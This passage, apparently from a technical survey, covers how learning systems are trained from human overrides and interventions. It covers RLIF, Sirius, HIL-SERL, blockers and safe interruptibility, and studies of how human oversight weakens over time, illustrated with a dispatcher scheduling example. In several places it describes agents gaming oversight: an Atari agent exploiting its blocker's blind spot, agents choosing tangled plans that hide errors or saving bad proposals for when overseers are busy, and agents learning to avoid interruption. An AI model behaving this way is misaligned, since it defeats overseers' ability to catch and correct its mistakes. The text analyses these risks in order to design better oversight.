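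Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated overseers whose skill and judgment they could set separately. On a task in which a one-legged robot hops forward, they used an overseer that scored about 15% as high as a reference expert. RLIF reached 108, on a scale where the reference expert scores 100, and HG-DAgger reached 25. The timing of takeovers mattered a great deal on a task in which a robot hand rotates a pen. RLIF averaged 78 there with informative takeovers and 35 with random ones. On the hopping task, however, RLIF still averaged 91 with random takeovers, which means that much of its performance there cannot have come from the overseer's judgment.

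With a real person supervising a robot arm, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance. It reached 100% success after 20 minutes, including resets and computation. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds of interaction.

Implementers need to check which step carries the penalty. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines a takeover penalty with copying human actions, and replays those actions more often when the agent's value estimates are higher for them than for its own. It attaches the penalty to the first step under human control, whereas RLIF attaches it to the last step before the takeover. In a drive of thousands of steps the difference is small, because the penalty propagates to earlier steps anyway. In a scheduling log where each override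 concerns one assignment, attaching the penalty to the human-controlled step would penalise the dispatcher's replacement instead of the agent's proposal.

### Reweighting the record around a takeover

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, use both timing and action. Their system, Sirius, copies recorded actions but gives them different weights. It sorts the data into four classes: initial demonstrations, human interventions, ordinary robot actions, and robot actions shortly before an intervention. If a class $c$ makes up a share $P(c)$ of the data and the designer wants it to have a share $P^*(c)$, the policy maximises

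$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)} \log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

Liu and colleagues weight the training data so that interventions make up half of the total weight, demonstrations keep their original share of the data, and actions just before an intervention get zero weight. Ordinary robot actions make up the rest. If a log contains 10% demonstrations, 10% interventions, 5% actions just before interventions and 75% ordinary robot actions, an intervention has a weight of 5, a demonstration 1 and an ordinary action about 0.53.

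The method assumes that corrections are worth copying, that the overseer reacts after a predictable delay, and that robot actions nobody interrupted are acceptable. Liu and colleagues measured an average reaction time of about two seconds, or 15 robot actions, and discarded that many actions before each override. This number does not apply to other work. A dispatcher could take a whole morning to make 15 assignments, and most of them would have nothing to do with the override.

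Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut onto a column and hanging a tool, and on two real ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. After three rounds of deployment and retraining, Sirius had the highest success rate on all four, and they report gains of 8% in simulation and 27% on real hardware over earlier methods. One operator, who had to watch constantly, supervised each task, so the results may reflect that person's habits. Success in simulation was highest when interventions made up half the weighted data. Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger share leaves the training data with too little variety.

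### Storing corrections in two buffers

In HIL-SERL, the system introduced in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), human overrides supply useful experience but carry no reward or penalty. The agent has a separate reward for completing the task. Every step goes into a replay buffer, a store of past experience used for training. Steps under human control also go into a second buffer, which starts with recorded demonstrations. Each training batch mixes examples from both buffers, so corrections make up a far larger share of the training examples than of the log.

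The update is ordinary reinforcement learning. A critic, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and training moves that estimate towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s'$ the next situation, $a'$ the policy's action there and $\gamma$ a discount slightly below 1. A poor correction does limited damage, because the critic judges it by what follows. The method therefore asks little of the overseer, but it needs a reliable signal of success, which is what the repair company lacks.

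HIL-SERL has become a standard comparison for later work, including *ReF-HIL* (2026), but it uses a lot of human labour. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran it on five tasks with a real robot arm. It succeeded in 83.67% of trials, but a person controlled the robot for 54.03% of training steps. Their own method needed 29 minutes of training to plug in a USB connector and 131 minutes to transfer a ring. If HIL-SERL trained for the same lengths of time, its operator steered for about 15 minutes on the first task and 51 on the second, and had to watch the rest of the time.

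### Training a blocker

Some actions are unacceptable even once, so in *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learn Atari games and block every action that would cause a catastrophe. The person replaced each blocked action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, the blocker, on situations and actions labelled "blocked" or "allowed". The blocker replaced the person for the rest of training. Because a missed catastrophe is worse than a false alarm, they set its threshold low enough to block any doubtful action.

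This assumes that the overseer recognises every catastrophe and can still avert it at the last moment. The overseer doesn't need to be good at the game, and an allowed action is assumed to be tolerable, not necessarily good.

After a person had watched each game for 4.5 hours, the blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. The researchers had chosen simple catastrophes for these games, such as moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong. In Road Runner the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, which can happen in many ways. An early blocker worked for 16 million frames, until the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen to be killed. Dying there let it replay an easy level for more points, and the blocker didn't recognise the position. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the blocker.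 Deaths fell by a factor of 20, to 0.0001 per frame, but didn't stop.

Agents that received the penalty but were not blocked kept causing catastrophes at a low rate. In Pong, this happened because the agents forgot what they had learned. Once an agent stopped making the mistake, it got no new examples of it, and the probability it gave to the mistake fluctuated between one in a billion and 30%. A loop that learns only from overrides can have the same problem, because an agent that stops making a mistake also stops producing overrides to learn from.

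Success also makes new labels more expensive. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time to judge one observation, $\rho$ the number of observations per catastrophe and $N_{\text{cat}}$ the number of catastrophes that the blocker needs to see. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days.

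### How people intervene in practice

Many of these results depend on simulated overseers, so it matters whether real people behave like them. Teegavarapu and colleagues asked eight people with experience of operating robots to supervise a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. Across the 24 runs, people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of about 200,000 steps. To judge each action, the researchers trained a separate, highly successful policy for each task and used its estimates of how quickly the robot could still finish.

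Participants took over after a stretch in which the robot stopped making progress or lost ground, not because its latest action was bad. By the reference estimates, the robot's actions were about equally good just before takeovers and at other times. RLIF penalises only the last action before a takeover, so it often penalises an action that was no worse than usual and relies on discounting to carry the penalty back to the real cause.

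The corrections were also worse than one assumes when training a robot to copy them. After a typical corrective action, the task would take 3.16 times as long as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations by the same kind of people. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from finishing the task than when the takeover began. People also sometimes solved the task differently from the policy that the robot eventually learned, for example by grasping an object from the other side. A policy trained to copy both solutions may not follow either one consistently.

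From these findings, the researchers built a simulated overseer that steps in with one probability when progress over the last $k$ steps falls below a threshold, and with another probability otherwise. On data set aside for testing, it caught 61% of the steps where people were intervening, compared with 45% for an older model based on the quality of the latest action. Only 17.5% of its predictions were correct, so it is a rough guide to individual takeovers. But tests with it ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as tests with four real people. Tests with the older model ranked them differently, favouring HG-DAgger, which suggests that some published comparisons depend on an unrealistic overseer.

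### Using corrections as hints

Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that a correction is a hint about where to explore. Their algorithm, Q-OIL, gives human-controlled steps a bonus $b$ so that the agent tries similar actions, then uses the task reward to evaluate them. The obvious implementation backfires because a critic passes value backwards from each step to the one before, so the bonus also raises the value of the mistake that led to the correction. With a bonus of 0.5 and a discount of 0.99, the action just before the takeover gains 0.495 in value.

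Q-OIL avoids this with two critics. The task critic learns from the task reward alone. The optimistic critic adds the bonus, but takes its estimate of the future from the task critic:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b\,\mathbf{1}[\text{override}] + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\text{override}]$ is 1 on human-controlled steps and 0 elsewhere, so the bonus goes to the correction and adds nothing to the earlier mistake. The policy maximises the optimistic critic's estimate, plus a small term for copying the human. As overrides become rare, so does the bonus, which leaves the task reward as the main training signal. Performance was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but a version with a single critic got worse as the bonus grew.

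With four people supervising two simulated tasks, Q-OIL learned faster than five alternatives, and both HIL-SERL's method and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. On three tasks with a real arm, its success rate was 10–50% higher than that of the alternatives, with almost 30% less human effort. It also improved a pretrained two-armed robot, which put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of trials, while a method combining copying with reinforcement learning never did.

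RLIF failed here, despite its 20-minute success at peg insertion. The tasks, budgets and people all differed, and each team was testing its own method, so neither result shows which method is better in general. The quality of the corrections probably explains part of the difference. In further simulations by Teegavarapu and colleagues, copying was competitive when the overseer was perfect and fell behind as the overseer got worse. A company can measure how good its own overseers' corrections are before choosing an encoding.

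### When a trained module does the overriding

Since people tend to step in when progress stalls, a program that estimates progress can handle some of the interventions. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained such a module in *UniIntervene*. It predicts where the current action will lead and how valuable that position is. It then adds up how far recent gains have fallen short of an expected rate, giving more weight to the latest steps and to positions far from the goal. When the total gets too high, the module searches a memory of past interventions for a similar failure and steers the robot towards a good state that followed it.

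On five real tasks, adding the module to HIL-SERL cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%. Average success rose from 81% to 88%, but with 20 trials per task, that is seven more successes in 100 trials, which could be due to chance. Lin and colleagues, from the same group, later compared the two systems on a partly different set of tasks, and both succeeded 83.67% of the time. The reduction in human control is therefore better established than the gain in success. Deng and colleagues also warn that recovery may be unreliable for failures that the memory doesn't cover.

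UniIntervene++ learns when to help a robot during the robot's training. A scheduler repeatedly chooses one of three controllers: the learning policy, a correction that steers back towards a demonstrated path, or a program that assembles scripted movements from the estimated positions of objects. The scheduler's reward is the task reward minus a penalty for using help. The average success rate was 89.67%, and people controlled only 0.77% of steps.

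That figure measures human labour and is a poor guide to how independently the robot acted during training. Interventions of some form controlled the robot for 56.04% of steps, slightly more than HIL-SERL's human share, but a person controlled only about one in 73 of those steps. When Lin and colleagues removed the scripted program, success on the two tasks they checked fell to zero.

Automated corrections enter the demonstration buffer alongside human ones, and the policy trains on both. The automated corrections reflect what programmers and demonstrators knew beforehand and contain no human judgment of what the current agent is doing. If the repair company trained an automatic dispatcher on past overrides and stored its replacements as if a person had made them, the next automatic dispatcher would learn largely from the previous one's decisions. This self-reinforcement would look like steady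 human agreement in the log. Each correction therefore needs a label for its source.

A trained overseer can also determine which failures people see. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) describes a system that uses each round's intervention labels to train both the robots' policy and the anomaly predictors that monitor it in the next round. If people look only when a predictor raises an alarm, they won't label the kinds of failure it misses, so the next predictor will probably miss them too.

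UniIntervene++ includes a partial safeguard. At intervals, it leaves the learning policy in control for a fixed window and measures its progress against a demonstration. The window gets longer after the policy repeatedly passes this check and shorter after dangerous or stray movements. On the ring task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from 0% to 88%. Lin and colleagues did not test the system without these windows, so it is unknown how much the windows contributed.

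### The outcome nobody sees

An override leaves unknown what the agent's own choice would have led to, as in the earlier case where Ben replaced Ana. Collecting more overrides doesn't solve this, because every one of them is missing the outcome needed for comparison with the human's choice.

Teegavarapu and colleagues could estimate the missing half because they had a simulator and a strong reference policy. By their estimate, the human's action was better than the one the robot would have taken in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. The estimates come from a learned value function. They also concern people steering a robot arm by hand, and a dispatcher with time to think may do much better. Still, they show that it is risky to assume an override proves the agent wrong.

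Rescues also remove failures from the data. In Sirius, the operator made sure every task succeeded, so the deployment data contained no failed attempts. Liu and colleagues found that a standard method for learning values from recorded data performed poorly on this dataset. A critic trained only on successful attempts gets little information about which of the agent's actions would have failed.

When nobody intervenes, the outcome is visible but the overseer's opinion is not. The dispatcher may have approved the proposal, overlooked it or lacked the time to change it. Each encoding settles the question in its own way:

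| Encoding | What training does with a step nobody overrode | What that takes silence to mean |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Leaves it out | Nothing |
| RLIF | Gives it 0, the highest reward available | The action was fine |
| Sirius | Copies it at reduced weight, unless a takeover soon follows | The action was acceptable |
| HIL-SERL | Scores it by the task reward | Nothing |
| Blocker | Labels it as allowed | The action was not catastrophic |

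The absence of an override is stronger evidence that a proposal is good when the dispatcher checks more of the proposals. Suppose one proposal in ten is bad, and the dispatcher overrides every bad proposal they check and no good ones. If they check 90% of proposals, only 1.1% of those not overridden are bad. If they check 20%, the figure is 8.2%, hardly better than the original 10%. RLIF would give all the proposals that weren't overridden the same reward in both cases. The agent's score can also improve just because the dispatcher gets busier, which is one reason an override rate is hard to interpret as a measure of performance.

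The company can recover some of the missing information. Its software can record whether the dispatcher opened a proposal and distinguish explicit approvals from proposals that went through because time ran out. When a mistake would do little harm, the company can occasionally let the agent's choice stand and observe the result, much as UniIntervene++ does with its unassisted windows. Randomly auditing proposals, whether or not they were overridden, helps interpret the cases where the dispatcher did not intervene.

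Another option is to ask specific questions afterwards. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) trained agents to request help when they seemed to be permanently stuck, as when a robot has pushed an object out of reach. The person resets the scene and says whether particular earlier states were still recoverable. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so a binary search can find the turning point in 10,000 steps with 14 questions. On object manipulation tasks, agents needed about 100 interventions in 3 million steps, and nobody had to watch continuously. The method requires a single turning point. A day's schedule can go wrong and recover several times, so a dispatcher would have to review more of it.

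### One override, three lessons

At 8:00, the scheduling agent gives Ana a long job across town, and nobody objects. At 8:40, it proposes her for a 9:00 boiler repair. The dispatcher sees that she will be late and sends Ben, who arrives on time. In situations like the one at 8:40, the agent's policy has been choosing Ana 70% of the time, Ben 20% and Carl 10%.

**Copying** adds the situation at 8:40 to the data with Ben as the right answer. After one large training step (a full gradient step on the scores behind the probabilities), the policy chooses Ben 50% of the time, Ana 39% and Carl 10%. The agent has learned to send Ben on jobs like this. If the dispatcher picked Ben only because his name came first on the list, the agent learns that too. Its assignments at eight o'clock don't change.

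**Penalising** gives the proposal of Ana a reward of −1 without specifying who should have gone. A basic reinforcement learning step of the same size lowers Ana's probability to 59% and raises Ben's to 28% and Carl's to 13%. The penalty also reduces the value of the eight o'clock decision, to −0.63 if the discount is 0.9 and the agent still chooses Ana 70% of the time. This is useful here because the long job made Ana late. But if the dispatcher had replaced her because she had called in sick, the same calculation would penalise a good assignment.

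**Comparing** means giving the override to the preference learner as a judgment that Ben was better than Ana. If the reward model had scored Ana one point above Ben, it gave this judgment a probability of 27%, and training narrows the gap. The policy changes only when it is next trained against the new scores. What the policy learns depends on which features the reward model uses. If Ben had the longer drive and the reward model has no information about lateness, it may learn to score long drives higher.

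An override is also weaker evidence than a comparison the company asks for. The dispatcher made it under time pressure, may have considered only the replacement they chose, and knew about the agent's proposal before choosing. The allowance for careless answers that Christiano and colleagues used may therefore be too small. If the dispatcher's replacement is better only 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula implies a gap of only 0.4 points between the two assignments, and a model that treats every override as near-certain will exaggerate the difference. The company can estimate its own error rate by later showing the dispatcher some old pairs in random order, without saying which assignment was the agent's, and counting how often the dispatcher makes the same choice again.

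The best encoding may become clear only after months of use, so the company should store the event itself and not just the label derived from it. A useful record includes the information the agent had, what it proposed and with what probability, whether the dispatcher saw the proposal, who or what replaced it, and any reason given. It should also include the result of the visit, credited to the assignment that went ahead. If the record gave Ana's lateness as the reason, an engineer could later trace the fault to eight o'clock.

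## Reading the override rate when agent and overseer adapt to each other

The share of a scheduling agent's proposals that the dispatcher overrides depends on the dispatcher as much as on the agent. Training changes what the agent proposes, and how closely the dispatcher checks those proposals changes over months of watching the agent. This override rate usually falls over time. A manager who wants to know whether the agent is improving will probably look at it first, since it is already in the log.

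### Fewer overrides, more mistakes

Suppose that in January the agent gets 10% of its assignments wrong and the dispatcher catches 90% of those. By June the agent gets 8% wrong, but the dispatcher now catches only half. If the dispatcher never overrides a good assignment, 1,000 proposals turn out like this:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 100 | 80 |
| Overrides | 90 | 40 |
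| Wrong proposals that go ahead | 10 | 40 |

The agent now makes a fifth fewer mistakes, but four times as many reach customers. The override rate has fallen from 9% to 4%, which could be misread as the agent making less than half as many mistakes.

In general, if $e$ is the agent's error rate, $c$ the share of errors that the overseer catches and $f$ the share of good proposals that the overseer overrides anyway, then

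$$\text{override rate} = e\,c + (1 - e)\,f$$

The log gives only the left-hand side of the equation, not the three numbers on the right. If the dispatcher never overrides a good assignment ($f = 0$), an override rate of 4% could mean that the agent is wrong 4.4% of the time and the dispatcher catches 90% of errors, or that the agent is wrong 16% of the time and the dispatcher catches a quarter of them. Uncaught errors would be 0.4% of proposals in the first case and 12% in the second. Even a perfect agent would have a 4% override rate if the dispatcher changed one good assignment in 25 out of habit. Distinguishing these cases requires an independent check of the proposals that nobody overrode, such as a random audit.

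A preference learner that treats every proposal left alone as approved makes the manager's mistake and then trains on it. It labels 90 of the 100 wrong proposals correctly in January, but only 40 of 80 in June. Suppose the reward model turns a score $r$ into a probability of approval, $1/(1 + e^{-r})$. If it cannot distinguish between kinds of wrong proposal, it gives them a score of about −2.2 in January and 0 in June, even though the dispatcher's standards may not have changed.

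The damage is greater if some mistakes are harder to see than others. Perhaps half of June's wrong proposals would make a technician late, which is obvious on the dispatcher's map, and the other half would send someone without the right spare part, which only the job notes reveal. If the dispatcher catches only the late arrivals, the reward model's training data contains no evidence against forgetting the part, so the model scores those proposals like good work. If ignoring parts also shortens the driving, the next policy will ignore them more often. Errors could then rise to 12% of proposals while the catch rate falls to 25%. The override rate would drop again, to 3%, and the other 9% of proposals would be wrong without anyone noticing.

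### How closely people check an agent they trust

Code review resembles the dispatcher's job fairly closely. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes, the nearest thing to an override, fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on the code in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

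Requests for changes halved during the period. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew. But the agents also received updates during that time, and better code would attract fewer comments. Because the researchers had no direct measure of code quality, they could not determine whether the agents improved or the reviewers became less careful.

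One way to measure the catch rate is to plant decisions known to be wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

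Anthropic used these results to justify making the checker the default. The testers had none of their own work at risk, so people may do better on their own projects. The decline also happened within single sessions, which suggests that it came from tiredness or routine more than from trust built up over months. In ordinary use, Anthropic's customers approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. A company can therefore change its override rate just by changing what it asks the dispatcher to approve.

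The catch rate can also fall because the agent has improved. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones, even though they knew the proportion in advance. Taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate further, because voting amplifies an error that most voters share. Adding a second and third reviewer may therefore not help if every dispatcher sees mostly good proposals.

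In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells at 20% but varied the practice images, for which people received the correct answer. When half the practice images showed cancerous cells, people missed fewer of them. A dispatcher could similarly practise on old schedules with many known mistakes.

The effort an override takes also affects how often people override. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People who had to correct each figure they marked as wrong accepted more wrong figures than people who only had to mark them. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, while people sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's tendency to accept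 an AI's errors seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. If the repair company starts requiring a written reason for each override, to get better training data, it may get fewer overrides from an equally faulty agent. Making the reasons optional would avoid some of this problem.

A reviewer who pays attention can still give an answer that depends on the agent. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked on a realistic policy question with a coding agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When they later justified their choices,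 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. But a preference learner that counted these choices as approvals would record a strong human preference for whichever option the coin had picked. At the repair company, the agent could likewise be trained on its own habits, recorded as the dispatcher's preferences.

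### When people override good advice

An overseer can be wrong to override. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. Participants judged four blocks of ten recordings, in which the AI was right 90%, 60%, 50% and finally 0% of the time.

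In the first block, the AI gave nine correct recommendations and one wrong one. Participants were right 81% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting everything. They must have rejected between 0.9 and 1.9 of the correct recommendations on average, depending on how often they caught the error. A preference learner that treated each of those rejections as a correction would have learned that the correct recommendations were mistakes.

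By the last block their accuracy had dropped to 58%. The unaided accuracy of those who judged each recording before seeing the advice had not declined, but making that first judgment didn't protect them. With the advice, they scored 52% in the last block, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%.

The same experiment also gives some support for the override rate. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants' 58% accuracy means they overrode 58% of them. In the first block they overrode at most 29%. Before the researchers asked specifically about changes, only 12.5% of participants reported that the AI had got worse, but a log of overrides would have shown a sharp rise. A sudden, severe failure may therefore show up in the override rate even when overseers don't report it. Slow changes like those at the repair company are harder to see.

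Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) provide a larger comparison in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, with 416 raters and 3,957 questions about topics such as deceptive answers and unsafe plans. They took the majority view of three raters on each question. Unaided, these groups were right where the AI was wrong on 12.7% of questions, and wrong where the AI was right on 15.5%. Using the human answer whenever the two differed would therefore have slightly lowered accuracy compared with using the AI alone.

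Showing raters three candidate answers from the AI hardly changed their overall accuracy (62.5% to 61.7%), but their accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The AI errors that people could have corrected fell from 12.7% to about 7% of all questions. These differences come from comparing conditions and may not be entirely due to the assistance, but a second form of assistance produced a similar drop.

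But a dispatcher who rarely overrides isn't necessarily careless, because accepting advice can improve accuracy. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, four cardiologists diagnosed a heart valve disease more accurately with AI advice. A fifth, whose unaided accuracy was low, did not improve, which the researchers interpreted as resistance to changing old habits. This evidence is weak because they separated out that reader only after seeing the results.

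People may also change how they supervise without supervising less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports usage data from Anthropic's coding agent. New users let it run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users also interrupt more often, at about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. A manager who saw only the higher override rate would assume that experienced users were checking more individual steps, when they are checking fewer.

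Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, said they adjusted their effort to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. That can be sensible. In June, the dispatcher finds a mistake in 8 of every 100 proposals checked carefully, down from 10, so each check is a little less useful. Whether the time saved justifies 30 more uncaught mistakes per 1,000 proposals depends on how much harm a mistake does, and the dispatcher can't judge that without knowing how many mistakes get through. One participant said that an invented citation "snapped me out of it" and prompted more careful checking, but a mistake can only have that effect if someone notices it.

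### What an agent gains by avoiding overrides

The dispatcher's inattention does more harm if the agent can benefit from it. Suppose training subtracts one point for each override, so that the agent loses an average of 0.9 points for a wrong proposal in January and 0.5 in June. If sending a technician without the right part saves driving time worth 0.6 points, doing so lowers the agent's average score in January but raises it in June.

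An agent can also lower the penalty without waiting for the dispatcher to relax. Suppose it can plan a day in two ways. Simple plans are wrong 8% of the time and the dispatcher catches 90% of the errors, so the dispatcher overrides 7.2% of simple plans. Tangled plans are wrong 12% of the time, but the dispatcher catches only 40% of the errors and so overrides 4.8% of them. Training that penalises overrides favours the tangled plans, although uncaught errors rise from 0.8% of proposals to 7.2%. The agent only has to try both kinds of plan and keep the one that scores better, much as the Atari agent of Saunders and colleagues found the corner where its blocker failed.

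Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, distinguish two incentives of this kind. An agent with an adversarial state incentive steers towards situations where overrides are less likely, for instance by delaying difficult jobs until the dispatcher's busiest hour. An agent with an adversarial policy incentive avoids an override at the current step, for example by choosing a plan that looks acceptable at a glance. Whether an agent has either incentive depends partly on its learning algorithm.

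### Safe interruptibility

Even without a penalty, overrides can teach an agent to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Its designers wanted it to prefer carrying boxes in, and the person intervened only because of the rain.

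They call an agent safely interruptible if, after enough training, it acts as though nobody would ever interrupt it again, neither resisting interruptions nor seeking them. To define this, they treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy, much like the mixture of human and agent actions that Teegavarapu and colleagues use. The question is then whether the temporary policy affects the values the agent learns.

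In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, it does not. After taking action $a$ in situation $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in situation $s'$, Q-learning moves its estimate of the action's value towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward. The formula uses the best action available in $s'$, whatever the agent actually does there. Q-learning is therefore off-policy, meaning that it can learn the value of one policy while following another. Sarsa, a related algorithm, is on-policy and moves its estimate towards

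$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

where $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action that really comes next. If a person forces that action, its low value passes back to the step before.

Orseau and Armstrong give an example with a discount factor of 0.5. A bold action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state where the agent can keep getting 1 per step, but where a person may force it to take an action that gives no reward. A cautious action gives 0.9 per step and never leads to an interruption. Without interruptions, the total discounted reward is $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$ for the bold course and 1.8 for the cautious one.

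If the person interrupts half the time, Q-learning still computes $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$ for the bold action, because the best next action is still worth 2. The forced action earns nothing now and half of a future worth at most 2, so it is worth at most 1. Sarsa therefore computes 2 when nobody interrupts and at most 1.5 when someone does, averaging at most 1.75. That is below the cautious action's 1.8, so Sarsa settles on the cautious action and nobody interrupts it again.

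Safe Sarsa, a modified version of Sarsa, fixes this with a small change. It draws the next action in the update formula from the agent's own policy, even if a person has forced a different action. The robot-training system HIL-SERL uses an update of the same form.

Langlois and Everitt showed that this choice of next action matters more than the usual distinction between on-policy and off-policy algorithms, since an on-policy algorithm can ignore overrides too. Algorithms that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward cannot ignore them, because they compare policies only by total reward, which an override lowers. Such algorithms can acquire both adversarial incentives. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which are generally used to train language models from human feedback, can easily be made safely interruptible.

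Their proofs also depend on conditions that a real dispatcher may not meet. The agent has to keep trying every action in every situation, so the person must sometimes let it proceed, and the chance of interruption can approach certainty only gradually. If a dispatcher always cancels a certain kind of assignment, the agent can't learn what those assignments would have led to. Deleting the interrupted cases from the data can introduce a bias of its own. For example, if the dispatcher mostly intervenes on snowy days, the agent would learn about snow only from the days that went smoothly.

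Indifference has a cost as well. The warehouse robot keeps going out in the rain, and someone keeps having to carry it back.

### Learning from overrides without learning to prevent them

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has already written a correct reward, so an interruption contains no information about the task. The repair company, however, doesn't have a correct reward and uses overrides to find one.

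Suppose the company in the example above adds a penalty of 1 to the last action before each interruption. The bold action now earns 0.5 on average, and even with the best possible future it is worth at most $0.5 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.5$. Q-learning switches to the cautious action, as Sarsa did, because it was indifferent only to the forced action and the penalty is part of the reward. The switch is right if the person interrupted because the bold action was bad and wrong if the person was only reacting to rain, but the algorithm receives the same penalty in both cases.

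A designer wants the agent to learn from overrides without learning to prevent them, and these aims conflict. Penalizing overrides rewards the agent for any reduction in them, whether its proposals improve or the dispatcher sees less. Making the agent fully indifferent to overrides removes that incentive, but it also stops the agent from learning from them.

The conflict is mildest when the agent is graded on a separate measure of success, as in HIL-SERL. Without such a measure, the company can use overrides to train the reward model instead of penalising the policy directly. If the reward model is accurate, it gives a bad plan a low score whether or not the dispatcher would have noticed the problem, so the agent gains nothing by getting the plan past the dispatcher.

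That protection fails if silence counts as approval. In June, silence lowers the chance that a proposal is wrong only from 8% to 4.2%, and the preference learner needs an outside estimate of the catch rate to account for this. The estimate also has to track changes in that rate. If the dispatcher is too busy to check much after five o'clock, few late proposals will be overridden, and a reward model that takes the time of day as an input will score them higher. The agent can then raise its score by saving its worst assignments for the evening. Removing the time of day from the model's inputs would prevent this, but the model needs it to predict whether a technician will arrive on time, because traffic also varies with the hour.

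## Training on the reactions of live users

A dispatcher reviews the agent's proposals as part of the job. Most users of an AI product have no such duty. They are trying to get something done, so the developer has to infer what they think of the agent from what they do next. Developers still want these reactions because they cost little to collect and come from the people the product is for.

### Explicit and implicit signals

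Users rarely give explicit signals, which are deliberate verdicts such as a thumbs-up. According to *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users of Meta's chatbot can also mark a message with a heart, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages get one. The hearts are concentrated in companionable chats, recommendations and personal writing, so they provide little information about the rest of what the chatbot does.

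An implicit signal is behaviour from which the developer infers a verdict. There is far more of it, but each kind needs its own interpretation:

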